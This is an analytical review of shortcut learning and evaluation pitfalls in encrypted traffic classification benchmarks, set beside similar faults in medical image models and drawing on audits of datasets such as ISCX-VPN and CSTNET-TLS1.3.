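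Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The new figure is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it probably understates the model's ability. The cleaning removes questions that a model answers correctly using only the text, but keeps those where the text suggests a wrong answer. They advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

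*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise test, in which the lesion was digitally erased from each of 219 images. As a control, an edit of the same shape was made elsewhere in the original image. Nine commercial models still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of the erased images. They reported a lesion in only 9% to 31% of images that had never contained one, and in none of the blank images. The models were therefore responding to the images, but often to something other than the lesion.

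Some erasures may have left traces of the disease. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 they checked, and on those 20 the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, which reduced its error rate on erased lesions to 10%. But it did no better than the model they started from on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without. A remedy that works on artificial changes may therefore fail on natural ones, which is also a concern for ShortcutCatcher and its simulated network.

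### Point-by-point comparison

The medical faults correspond to four faults in traffic classification.

| Fault | Medical imaging | Encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data overlap | Repackaged datasets contain the training images | Packets from one flow are in both sets |
| The label depends on the source | Positive and negative images come from different collections | Each application's traffic comes from a few machines |
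| Equipment leaves traces | Scanner settings, device fingerprints | File format, unfinished checksums |
| The main input is unnecessary | Models answer questions without the image | Random bytes can replace the payload |

Source confounding and shared flows both let a model predict the label without recognising the disease or the application, but they need different remedies. Keeping all the data from each flow or patient in the same split prevents overlap but does not remove confounding by source, as Zech and colleagues found with hospitals and Yu and colleagues found with machines.

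The clues also last for different lengths of time. A flow's sequence numbers are useless once the connection closes, so a classifier that relies on them will fail on the same network the next day. A hospital may keep a scanner for years, and a model that recognises the scanner could continue to score well there. The medical shortcut is therefore harder to discover in use, because it may not fail until the model moves to another hospital or the hospital changes its equipment.

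Traces of equipment should be easier to remove from traffic than from images. Header fields have known positions, so a researcher can delete the link type or recalculate a checksum exactly. Bender and colleagues could not remove device fingerprints this way because the fingerprints are mixed with the signal from the tissue. But deleting header fields often achieves little because a model can get the same information from other fields, as Wickramasinghe and colleagues found with ET-BERT.

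Removing the image and randomising the payload are similar tests. The leading multimodal models lost accuracy without the images, so the images contributed something, but YaTC lost no accuracy when random bytes replaced the encrypted payload. A medical benchmark could be made to depend on the image by writing better questions, whereas no change to a traffic benchmark can make a well-encrypted payload informative.

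### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference is that a radiograph contains signs of disease, while a well-encrypted payload contains no information about the application beyond the payload's length. Better data might therefore fix a COVID-19 detector that fails elsewhere, as the Henry Ford model suggests, but it would not give a classifier of single encrypted payloads anything more to learn.

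This contrast applies to payloads, not to traffic as a whole. *ProtoTab* (2026) notes that headers, packet order and timing remain visible, and netFound's results on whole flows suggest that these features can be highly informative. A whole flow is therefore more comparable to a radiograph than a payload is, and the medical approach of collecting more balanced data makes sense for whole flows.

Another difference is that a person can see a marker on an X-ray but would not notice a pattern in sequence numbers. If a model highlighted the corner of an image, a radiologist would know that something was wrong. A highlighted group of bytes in traffic means little until someone works out which field it belongs to.

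However, the advantage of medical images is limited, because people can still miss shortcuts in them. Zech and colleagues did not notice inverted colours until after their experiments, and contrast, sharpness and device noise can be hard or impossible to see. Traffic has a different advantage, because public standards define every header field. TCP connections start from random sequence numbers, so researchers can rule out these numbers as evidence of the application before training a model. They could therefore have predicted the main shortcut in traffic from the protocol. No such document lists the pixels that cannot indicate pneumonia, so researchers who studied radiographs often had to discover shortcuts by experiment.

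Finally, network adversaries adapt. A malware author who learns that a detector relies on a certain window size or packet length can change that value in the malware's traffic. Pneumonia doesn't change to avoid detection, so a medical model that passes a good test is less likely to stop working because someone has studied it. This difference matters mainly for malware detection, since most websites and applications have no reason to evade a classifier.

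Performance can also decline without an adversary. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) notes that new classes of traffic constantly emerge and old ones change, and gives this as a reason to have models select features automatically. In medicine, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period and ended almost a year later.

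### Whether external validation would expose traffic shortcuts

External validation exposed many of the medical shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss shortcuts present in both the training and external data. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a model could use sex as a clue and do well on the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

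The earlier worked example shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose a second laboratory recorded its data in much the same way as the benchmark, so that the artefact agreed with the label 90% of the time there. A model that followed the artefact would score 90% on this external test, and one that followed the real signal would score 75%. The first model would seem to generalise well, but it would be right only half the time on an operator's network.

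The warning does not apply to shortcuts based on sequence numbers, because they cannot carry over to new connections. Any external test or per-flow split of the original data would expose them.

Other traffic shortcuts could survive an external test:

- **File format.** Most of the VPN files in ISCX-VPN lack Ethernet headers, which most likely reflects where on the computer the recording software captured the tunnel. A second laboratory that recorded VPN traffic in the same way would probably reproduce the difference. A monitoring device elsewhere on the network would not.
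- **Server names.** If researchers label both datasets by the server name and leave it in the input, a model can copy the label in each.
- **Server addresses.** Two laboratories that visit the same website may reach the same server. The external test would then show that the model works on another client network, but not that it would work after the website moved.

The unfinished checksums in Zhao and colleagues' app datasets are a real case, because the later recordings contained them too.

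A second dataset is therefore useful only if the suspected link between artefact and label is weaker or absent in it. Bender and colleagues recommend reporting performance at several levels of correlation between device and disease, to show whether a model relies on the device. For traffic, researchers could record every application on every machine with every capture method, then choose test sets in which the links between application and machine or capture method disappear or reverse. This would cover only the artefacts they thought of, but they would not have to rely on a second dataset that happened to differ in the right way.

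A poor score on external data can also be misleading. Zech and colleagues point out that differences in labelling or disease severity can raise or lower an external score. With traffic, a slower connection or an updated application could lower the score of a classifier that relied only on legitimate signals such as packet timing and size. External tests are also harder to arrange for traffic. Most hospitals have images of pneumonia, but traffic datasets often cover different applications. A model trained on the 120 websites in CSTNET-TLS1.3 can be scored only on new recordings of those sites.

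## Traffic classification and the known pitfalls of machine learning in security

Researchers could have anticipated many of the faults in the traffic studies without the expense of recording new traffic for an external test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) had already described ten common pitfalls. The paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2022, the year Lin and colleagues introduced ET-BERT. Most of the faults in the traffic studies match at least one of the ten, some only loosely.

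### The ten pitfalls and how common they were

Arp and colleagues looked for the pitfalls in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, on subjects such as malware detection, intrusion detection and website fingerprinting. Two reviewers from a team of six assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present to settle any disputes. Before these discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

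The last column of the table shows the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present. These figures come from a shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024).

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
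| Data snooping | The model learns from data it would not have in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on artefacts unrelated to the security problem | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | The model's final settings depend on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simpler or competing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores ignore what the application needs, such as few false alarms | 33% |
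| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation of the scores ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The tests take place only in a laboratory, with no discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers do not consider attacks on the model itself | 17% |

Including papers in which a pitfall was only partly present raises the figures to 90% for sampling bias and 73% for data snooping. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls.

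Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages are not precise estimates for the whole field. The percentages probably understate how common some pitfalls are, because the reviewers counted a pitfall only if the paper, its code or its data clearly showed it. Spurious correlations are especially easy to miss, since many papers include no analysis of what the model relies on.

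The team also surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. When asked whether data snooping is easy to avoid, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed. Arp and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers lack a shared understanding of the term.

### Data snooping and spurious correlations

Data snooping is the security field's name for data leakage. Arp and colleagues distinguish three types:

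- Test snooping is any use of the test set before the final evaluation. Examples include choosing features with the help of the test data and calculating normalisation factors over the whole dataset.
- Temporal snooping means ignoring how the data depend on time, for example by training on newer malware than the model has to detect in the test. It also includes relying on well-known old datasets, because researchers already know from earlier papers what works on them.
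- Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that would not be available in practice. An example is removing outliers according to statistics of the training and test data combined.

Arp and colleagues attribute spurious correlations to artefacts that correlate with the label but have nothing to do with the security problem. If most attacks in a dataset come from one part of the network, a model may learn that range of IP addresses instead of what an attack looks like. Sampling bias is a common cause, as is confounding, in which an outside factor happens to correlate with the label and leaves traces in the data. Arp and colleagues accept that the same correlation can be a valid signal in another setting, so they advise researchers to define the system's objective in advance and check what the model has learned against it. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar case-by-case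 approach for header fields.

### How much a pitfall can change a result

Arp and colleagues used Kitsune, a well-known intrusion detector, to test the effect of an inappropriate baseline. Kitsune calculates 115 features for each packet and passes them through small neural networks trained to recognise normal traffic. The test recording covered 119 minutes of traffic on a wireless network of three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware began to spread.

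Kitsune was compared with a rule that used a single feature, the number of packets in a ten-second window, and raised an alarm whenever this number fell outside the range found in clean traffic. The rule had an AUC of 0.998, against 0.968 for Kitsune. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune detected 88.2%.

The rule did so well because the packet rate changed sharply after 74 minutes, when all benign activity also seemed to stop. A good score on this recording therefore cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. The result does not show that counting packets would catch Mirai in practice, where an infection would probably account for a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune would fail on other attacks.

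Another of their experiments shows the difference between changing only the test data and changing the training data as well. Two published methods identified programmers from the style of their entries in a coding competition. Contestants often paste the same personal template into every entry, including code they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files only, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was 6% and 7% below the original. The original models had relied heavily on the templates, but real differences in style were enough for almost the same accuracy. ET-BERT lost far more when Zhao and colleagues retrained it without sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps.

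### Which pitfalls the traffic studies fell into

| Fault in traffic research | Pitfall | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Packets from one flow are in both training and test data | Data snooping, nearest to test snooping | Loose |
| Each application's traffic comes from a few machines | Sampling bias and spurious correlations | Close |
| The file format or an unfinished checksum reveals the label | Spurious correlations | Close |
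| Old datasets contain unencrypted traffic | Sampling bias | Close |
| Background traffic has the application's label | Label inaccuracy | Close |
| No simple classifier uses the same header fields | Inappropriate baseline | Partial |
| Imperfect ciphers serve as the explanation for high scores | None | – |

The per-packet split fits the general definition of data snooping but is harder to assign to one of the three types. Test snooping is the closest, since information about the test flows reaches the model during training. But in all of Arp and colleagues' examples of test snooping, researchers use the test set itself too early. A researcher who splits packets at random may not use the test packets until the final evaluation, but information still leaks because the training set contains other packets from the same flows.

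Temporal snooping also fits in part, because a random split puts some packets from later in the flow than the test packet into the training set. But splitting the packets by time would not solve the problem, since the earlier packets also reveal the flow's sequence numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan's category of dependence between training and test examples describes the problem better. A traffic researcher who carefully checked their work against Arp and colleagues' list of snooping types could therefore have missed the main fault.

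Recording traffic on only a few machines involves two pitfalls, sampling bias and the spurious correlation it creates between machine and application. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) adds that the same can happen when researchers record an application during a single period or under constant conditions. The state of the operating system or the background traffic can then correlate with the label.

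Sampling bias can also come from old data. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most proposed classifiers of encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic, because the researchers relied on datasets from before 2018. Continuing to use such old datasets may also count as temporal snooping.

Some labels are inaccurate because a recording of one application usually contains unrelated connections too. *How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026), an audit of traffic benchmarks, warns that if flows inherit the label of a larger recording, some labels cannot be predicted from the model's input. Wrong labels normally lower a test score, but they may not under a per-packet split, because training on some packets of a mislabelled flow teaches the model the same wrong label for the rest. About 5% of the packets in ISCX-VPN are unrelated to their labels, so a score of 99% on the uncleaned data would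 itself have been suspicious.

The pitfall of an inappropriate baseline applies only partly. Lin and colleagues compared ET-BERT with earlier methods, but not with a simple classifier that used the same header fields. Under a per-packet split, such a classifier would probably have come close to ET-BERT's score, as Zhao and colleagues' random forest did even without IP addresses. That result would have raised doubts about whether the benchmark required a large pre-trained model, although it would not have identified the leak.

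Lin and colleagues claimed that ET-BERT detects imperfections in ciphers. That claim rested on an error in statistical reasoning rather than machine learning, so none of the ten pitfalls covers it.

### Earlier warnings from related fields

The nearest precedent is website fingerprinting, in which an attacker tries to identify which web pages someone visits through Tor. The attacker records their own visits to a set of pages and trains a classifier on the size, direction and timing of the packets. By 2014, researchers had reported success rates above 90% on sets of 100 pages.

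*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when the victim's circumstances differ from the attacker's. It changed one condition at a time and kept the others as constant as possible. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier on 100 web pages.

| Difference between training and test | Same conditions | Different conditions |
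|---|---|---|
| Another page starts loading half a second later | 77% | 10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 in training, 2.4.7 in testing | 76% | 16% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 in training, 3.5.2.1 in testing | 76% | 72% |
| Leuven in training, New York in testing | 67% | 9% |
| Singapore in training, New York in testing | 76% | 69% |

Accuracy also fell below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed. The machine in Leuven was on a university network, while the other two were in data centres owned by one company, so the effect of location probably has little to do with distance.

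These failures differ from ET-BERT's because the fingerprinting classifiers used packet sizes, directions and timing, which do depend on the page. They still failed when conditions changed, so removing leaks and header artefacts from a traffic benchmark is not enough to show that a classifier will work elsewhere. However, Juarez and colleagues trained each classifier under a single set of conditions. An attacker targeting one person could imitate that person's set-up, and one with more resources could train on many browsers and networks.

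*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined how time affects malware detection by re-testing two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With a random split, F1 was 0.91 for DREBIN and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, F1 fell to 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

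One reason is that malware comes in families of closely related variants. A random split will usually put at least one member of each family in the training set, much as a per-packet split puts packets from the same flow in both the training and test sets. In real use, new families keep appearing. Both this leak and real changes in malware over time contribute to the fall in F1, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

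A high proportion of malware in the data can hide the problem. MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 even with the correct time order when 90% of the apps in both the training and test data were malware. That is close to the proportion behind its published score of up to 0.99. A detector that labelled every app malicious would have an F1 of 0.95 on the same test data, since its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1.

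Intrusion detection had similar problems. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven popular datasets, most of them recorded on artificial test networks, and 38 papers that used them. In one dataset, every denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a server with requests) targeted the same default web page. The server's replies to these attacks therefore almost always had the same total size, within 1%, and no benign flow had that size. A random forest with three features matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network that uses up to 100 values per flow.

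Attacks on closed ports produced large numbers of nearly identical flows, so a random split put near-copies in both the training and test sets. None of the 38 papers mentioned this. A per-flow split would not have helped, because the near-copies are separate flows.

Flood and colleagues also re-tested CADE, a system for detecting traffic unlike anything in its training data. Its developers had left in a timestamp, which could reveal the attacks because each took place within a short period. Without the timestamp, F1 on infiltration attacks fell from 1.00 to 0.05, but this test used data with known errors in the labels and features. On a corrected version, removing the timestamp reduced F1 to zero for password guessing but made almost no difference for the other two attacks. The results are therefore better evidence of bad data than of a general reliance on timestamps. *Error Prevalence in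 NIDS datasets* documents many errors in this dataset and its predecessor, including errors in how the attacks were carried out and labelled.

*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, January 2025) extended the criticism to networking research as a whole. Willinger and colleagues examined nine models from eight papers whose results they could reproduce. The models all had F1 scores close to 1, and they included ET-BERT, YaTC, Kitsune and Wei Wang and colleagues' VPN detector. Willinger and colleagues call a model credible if it performs well in new settings and people understand how it makes its decisions. They concluded that none of the nine was credible and that the training data were the cause in every case.

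This is a useful warning but weak evidence about how common the problem is, because Willinger and colleagues describe their search for papers as informal and ad hoc, and they relied mainly on Trustee, which members of the team had developed. A Trustee tree can match a model's answers without matching how the model reaches them, as happened with the VPN detector. The later occlusion experiments and per-flow tests are better evidence about ET-BERT and YaTC.

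### Whether the warnings changed practice

A newer review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), gives some indication of whether security researchers became more careful. It covers all 72 security papers that used or tested large language models (LLMs) at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, including the four conferences in the earlier review. Arp and two of his co-authors on the earlier review also co-wrote this one.

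Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls, some of them specific to LLMs, and found at least one in every paper. The most common pitfall, fully present in 74% of papers, was not identifying the exact version of the model. Data leakage was present or likely in 65%. In more than half of those cases, the reviewers inferred the leak without direct proof, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training data were collected. Spurious correlations were present or likely in 31%.

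The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely, compared with 22% in the earlier review. The two reviews used different lists of pitfalls, so the lower share does not show that researchers became less open. None of the 62 papers with an unclear model version mentioned the problem, and without that pitfall the share would be about 21%, close to the earlier figure. The share for data leakage alone was also 21%.

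The earlier warning therefore seems to have had little effect on how often researchers admit to pitfalls. The comparison cannot rule out some benefit, because the two reviews cover different kinds of research and nobody knows what the newer papers would have been like without the warning.

Traffic classification has shown signs of change since the re-tests. *ProtoTab* cites losses of more than 20 points in the re-tests as a reason to keep flows whole, and *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes the server name for every method it compares. Re-tests of well-known models may have been more persuasive than general lists of pitfalls, but a few examples cannot establish this. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (September 2026) still describes random per-packet splits as common in existing studies.

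### Whether researchers can avoid the pitfalls

A security researcher might object that some of these standards are impossible to meet. Real traffic contains private information, so network operators rarely release it, and it is hard to determine which connections were malicious. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that researchers have long recognised scarce data as a major obstacle. Attackers also change their methods, so even a representative dataset goes out of date. In *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, even retrained detectors did not always perform consistently over time.

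Arp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot always prevent sampling bias, inaccurate labels or lab-only evaluation. Evertz and colleagues likewise acknowledge that leakage is hard to rule out when a company does not disclose its model's training data.

But the objection does not justify the per-packet split. The same public recordings already contained the addresses and ports needed to group packets, so researchers could have kept flows whole. They could also have trained a random forest on the header fields with little effort. Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers need only record dates to test on later data, without predicting what attackers will do.

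The objection is stronger for host-disjoint splits, which cannot make up for a dataset recorded on only a few machines. Only new recordings fully solve this problem, and they take time and money.

Researchers can partly fix some of the other problems. In Android research, many datasets combine harmless apps from Google's store with malware from Chinese stores, so a detector can learn to recognise the store. Arp and colleagues avoided this by training and testing within one store at a time. F1 was between 0.81 and 0.88, compared with 0.89 when they ignored the apps' origin. They also showed that bad labels can sometimes be repaired. Reversing 9.7% of the labels in a malware dataset lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73, and an automatic cleaning method raised it to 0.93. Random errors like these are probably easier to find than a whole recording of background traffic with the wrong label.

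Researchers who cannot fix a pitfall can still limit their claims. Arp and colleagues did not count a pitfall as present if researchers had narrowed their conclusions to allow for it. A team with Skype traffic from two laptops, for example, could claim only that its model recognises Skype on those laptops.

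## What a benchmark score in this field measures

The studies of encrypted traffic classifiers claimed more than success on particular laptops. Lin and colleagues, for example, took ET-BERT's scores on public datasets as evidence that it can find patterns in encrypted payloads. Whether a score supports such a claim is a question of construct validity. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers had to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks and defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure.

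### From a score to an ability

Getting from "this model scored 98% on this dataset" to "this model can classify encrypted traffic" takes at least five premises:

1. The traffic in the dataset is encrypted.
2. The labels correctly state what produced the traffic.
3. The test examples are new to the model.
4. The task is hard enough that a trivial method would not get a similar score.
5. The dataset resembles the traffic on real networks.

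A model may have the ability even if one of these is false, but its score is then poor evidence of it.

### Whether the traffic is encrypted

Wickramasinghe and colleagues audited five public datasets by checking whether each TCP or UDP session used TLS, DTLS (a version of TLS for UDP) or QUIC (a newer encrypted protocol that also runs over UDP). They counted every other session as unencrypted. By this method, 98.9% of sessions in ISCX-VPN, 94.7% in USTC-TFC and 89.3% in a collection of Tor recordings were unencrypted. CSTNET-TLS1.3 contained only encrypted sessions.

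The audit's method misses some encryption. ISCX-VPN includes SFTP and SCP file transfers, which rely on SSH, a separate encrypted protocol, and Skype calls, which used Skype's own encryption. The audit's rule counts both as unencrypted.

Counting sessions also gives a two-packet exchange the same weight as a streamed film. Huang and Yang, in *How Are Flows Labeled?*, removed protocols unrelated to the applications from ISCX-VPN and lost 82% of the flows, though Zhao and colleagues had lost only 5% of the packets with the same filter. Flow counts by Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, show a similar gap. Recordings of SFTP, SCP and FTPS, three ways of transferring files over an encrypted connection, hold about 28% of the packets in ISCX-VPN but only 4% of the distinct port combinations. A model that classifies single packets therefore had much more encrypted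 data to learn from than the 98.9% figure suggests.

But background traffic cannot explain the whole result. If the two audits counted sessions the same way, about 94% of the sessions left after filtering would still have had no TLS, DTLS or QUIC.

VPN tunnels should be the audit's largest omission. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which made ISCX-VPN, reports in *VPN 2016* that it connected to a VPN provider using OpenVPN over UDP, which is not one of the three protocols. But at least some of the VPN files contain no tunnel. In *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification*, Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues (2022) opened a VPN recording of the chat program ICQ and could read the message "how are you today". In a VPN recording of Netflix, most packets travelled directly to or from a Netflix address on port 80, the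 port for unencrypted web traffic. A real tunnel would appear as a single connection between the user and the VPN server.

Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that the packets were either recorded before they reached the VPN software or never encrypted. The first explanation would also fit Jacobs and colleagues' observation that about 90% of the VPN files have no Ethernet headers. Jorgensen and colleagues name only four files, so it is unclear how many others have the same fault.

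The assumption that the traffic is encrypted therefore holds for CSTNET-TLS1.3 and fails for the two older datasets, but 98.9% is a poor measure of how badly it fails. The share of readable payload bytes in the packets that a model is trained on would be a better measure.

### Whether the labels are right

If the VPN files contain no tunnels, the label "VPN" is misleading too. An operator monitoring a real VPN user sees one stream that mixes the traffic of all applications. A model trained on these files instead receives a separate flow for each connection, with the real server's address attached. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest sending the recordings through a VPN and capturing them again.

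The application labels have a different problem, which is that the dataset includes traffic from unrelated programs. The makers of ISCX-VPN write that they closed all unnecessary programs while recording, but *Open-Source Framework for Encrypted Internet and Malicious Traffic Classification* (2022) lists Dropbox and BlueStacks, which runs Android apps on a computer, among the sources of unrelated traffic. Jorgensen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BlueStacks produced 65% of the flows.

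Cherepanov and colleagues found that 5355 was one of the two most common destination ports in ISCX-VPN. Windows computers use this port for Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution (LLMNR), which looks up the names of other devices on the local network. A computer may send these lookups whichever application is running, so the same kind of lookup is labeled "Skype" in a Skype recording and "Spotify" in a Spotify recording.

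Huang and Yang calculated how much such labels limit a classifier. They randomised addresses, ports, server names and other fields specific to a connection, then grouped flows whose first 20 packets looked identical. A classifier has to give every flow in a group the same answer, so it must make errors if the group contains several labels. They measured the best possible result in balanced accuracy, which is the average over classes of the share of each class that the model recognises:

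BA_max = (1/K) Σ_g max_c (n_gc / n_c)

K is the number of classes, n_c is the number of flows in class c, and n_gc is the number of those flows in group g. Suppose two applications have 100 flows each, and 40 flows of each are identical name lookups. The best classifier recognises each application's 60 distinctive flows, but it can assign the 80 lookups to only one application. It correctly classifies all of that application's flows and 60% of the other's, so its balanced accuracy is 80%.

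For the 16 applications in ISCX-VPN, the ceiling was 62.4%. It rose to 84.4% after Huang and Yang removed LLMNR and other unrelated protocols, but 70% of the remaining flows still looked identical to a flow with a different label. The ceiling was 88.1% for USTC-TFC and almost 100% for CSTNET-TLS1.3.

NetMamba's reported accuracy of 98.1% on whole flows from ISCX-VPN is compatible with these ceilings, because NetMamba also had payload bytes and header fields that Huang and Yang had randomised. But its score must have depended on that extra input, on an easier selection of flows, or on the greater weight that ordinary accuracy gives to common classes. Identical inputs can have different labels that are all correct. In another dataset, phone logs confirmed that 321 applications had each opened TCP connections that looked exactly alike, because these contained only the opening and closing packets.

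Even a small share of wrong labels can raise a classifier's accuracy while making the training data worse. Huang and Yang used MIRAGE, a dataset of Android traffic in which the phone's logs show which application opened each connection. They gave every flow in a recording the label of that recording's most common application. This changed only 4.5% of the labels but removed 23 of the 47 applications from the training labels. Training a small neural network on the changed labels raised its accuracy against the correct labels from 21.7% to 34.5%, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 23.0% to 16.9%.

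Cherepanov and colleagues also examined how closely ports match the labels. They described each flow in ISCX-VPN by its source port, destination port and protocol. On average, 87% of an application's combinations occurred in no other application, and these accounted for 78% of its packets. They concluded that many classes are easy to separate by ports alone.

This conclusion goes too far, because a computer usually picks its source port more or less at random from thousands of options. Suppose two applications each open 1,000 connections to port 443 and draw their source ports from the 16,384 in the standard dynamic range. About 94% of each application's port combinations would be absent from the other, even though the ports reveal nothing about the application. A unique combination identifies a flow, which helps a classifier only if its training data include labelled packets from that flow.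 Destination ports are better evidence when an application has one of its own.

In a related experiment, decision trees that used only the two ports and the TCP sequence number were 93.3% accurate, probably because packets from the same flows were in both the training and test data. A neural network that read the first 600 bytes of each packet, without IP addresses, scored about the same, at 93.6%. This network relied on the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgment numbers, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% when the researchers masked them in the test data. A network retrained without these fields still reached 91.1%.

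The labels in CSTNET-TLS1.3 come from the server name, so they identify the server that a flow connects to, not necessarily the website a person was visiting. The labels are also hard to check, since Huang and Yang could recover the server name from only 5% of the published flows.

### Whether the examples are new and the task is hard

A per-packet split violates the assumption that test examples are new, and even a per-flow split may violate it if many flows are nearly identical.

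In *Lightweight Traffic Classification*, Pesek, Luxemburk and Hynek (2025) tested how well a very simple method performs on eight popular datasets. Their one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test flow the label of the most similar training flow. It uses only the sizes and directions of the first ten packets and the time between them. The table compares some of its results with recent published ones, most of them from deep-learning models.

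| Dataset and task | Published accuracy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX-Tor, Tor or not | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2017, type of attack | 95.8% | 99.8% |
| VNAT, VPN or not | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| USTC-TFC, type of malware | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| ISCX-VPN, application | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| ISCX-VPN, service | 81.7% | 74.4% |

Pesek and colleagues write in their abstract that the nearest-neighbour method matches or outperforms deep models on all eight datasets, but in their results it did so on only six. It lost by two points on USTC-TFC and by about seven on each of the two ISCX-VPN tasks. They suggest that the published ISCX-VPN model did better because it also used payloads, which would be a doubtful advantage in a dataset with readable payloads. The published ISCX-VPN figures used in the comparison are far below the 98% reported for YaTC and NetMamba, so the comparison does not show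 that a nearest-neighbour method could match those scores.

Pesek and colleagues attribute the strong results to sample redundancy: many flows are nearly identical, so the dataset contains far fewer distinct examples than its size suggests. They support this by training the classifier on smaller and smaller samples. The median loss of accuracy was less than one point with 10% of the training data and less than three points with 1%. Only the two ISCX-VPN tasks lost noticeably more.

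Redundancy could explain this result, but the classes could also be easy to tell apart. If every video call differs clearly from every file transfer, a few examples of each will be enough, even if no two flows are alike. The difference matters because an easy task may stay easy on a real network, but that network may not contain near-copies of the training flows. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing test flows that closely match a training flow and scoring the classifier on the rest. Jerabek and colleagues' count of repeated packet sequences makes redundancy the more likely explanation for at least some datasets.

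In either case, a high score on most of these datasets is not evidence that a task needs deep learning. The VNAT result also shows that a cleaner dataset can still be too easy for some purposes. Jorgensen and colleagues built VNAT to avoid the faults of ISCX-VPN, and captured its VPN traffic between the VPN client and server, where the tunnel is visible. They captured the other traffic at a different point, so a model that detects VPN use could still benefit from differences between the two points.

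### Whether the dataset resembles real networks

A dataset can contain only correctly labelled, encrypted traffic and still leave out most of what an operator would see. To measure this, Huang and Yang recorded visits to 61 websites and used the browser's logs to trace 36,143 flows to the visits that caused them. They applied a common rule for building datasets, which keeps a flow only if its server name belongs to the website's own domain. This rule kept 13.6% of the flows. Nearly all the others went to outside servers, such as those of advertising, analytics or content-delivery companies.

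They trained three classifiers on the flows that passed the rule, then tested each one on similar flows and on all flows from the visits. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did best. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Flows that match the website's name | All flows from the visits |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.1% | 39.2% |
| YaTC | 44.5% | 29.7% |
| ET-BERT | 39.2% | 26.2% |

Most of XGBoost's loss came from its narrow training data. When Huang and Yang trained it on all kinds of flows, it scored 78.0% on the matching flows and 72.7% on the full set. A researcher who had the missing flows could therefore fix the problem, but datasets such as CSTNET-TLS1.3 include no record of what their makers left out.

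The column to treat as the true score depends on the purpose. The filtered test is reasonable for an operator who wants to prioritise connections to a video service, because the operator needs to recognise that service's servers. Someone who wants to know which website a person visited has to deal with all the flows. Huang and Yang accept the filtered test as valid if researchers claim only the narrower ability. They also warn that the losses may be larger or smaller in other datasets.

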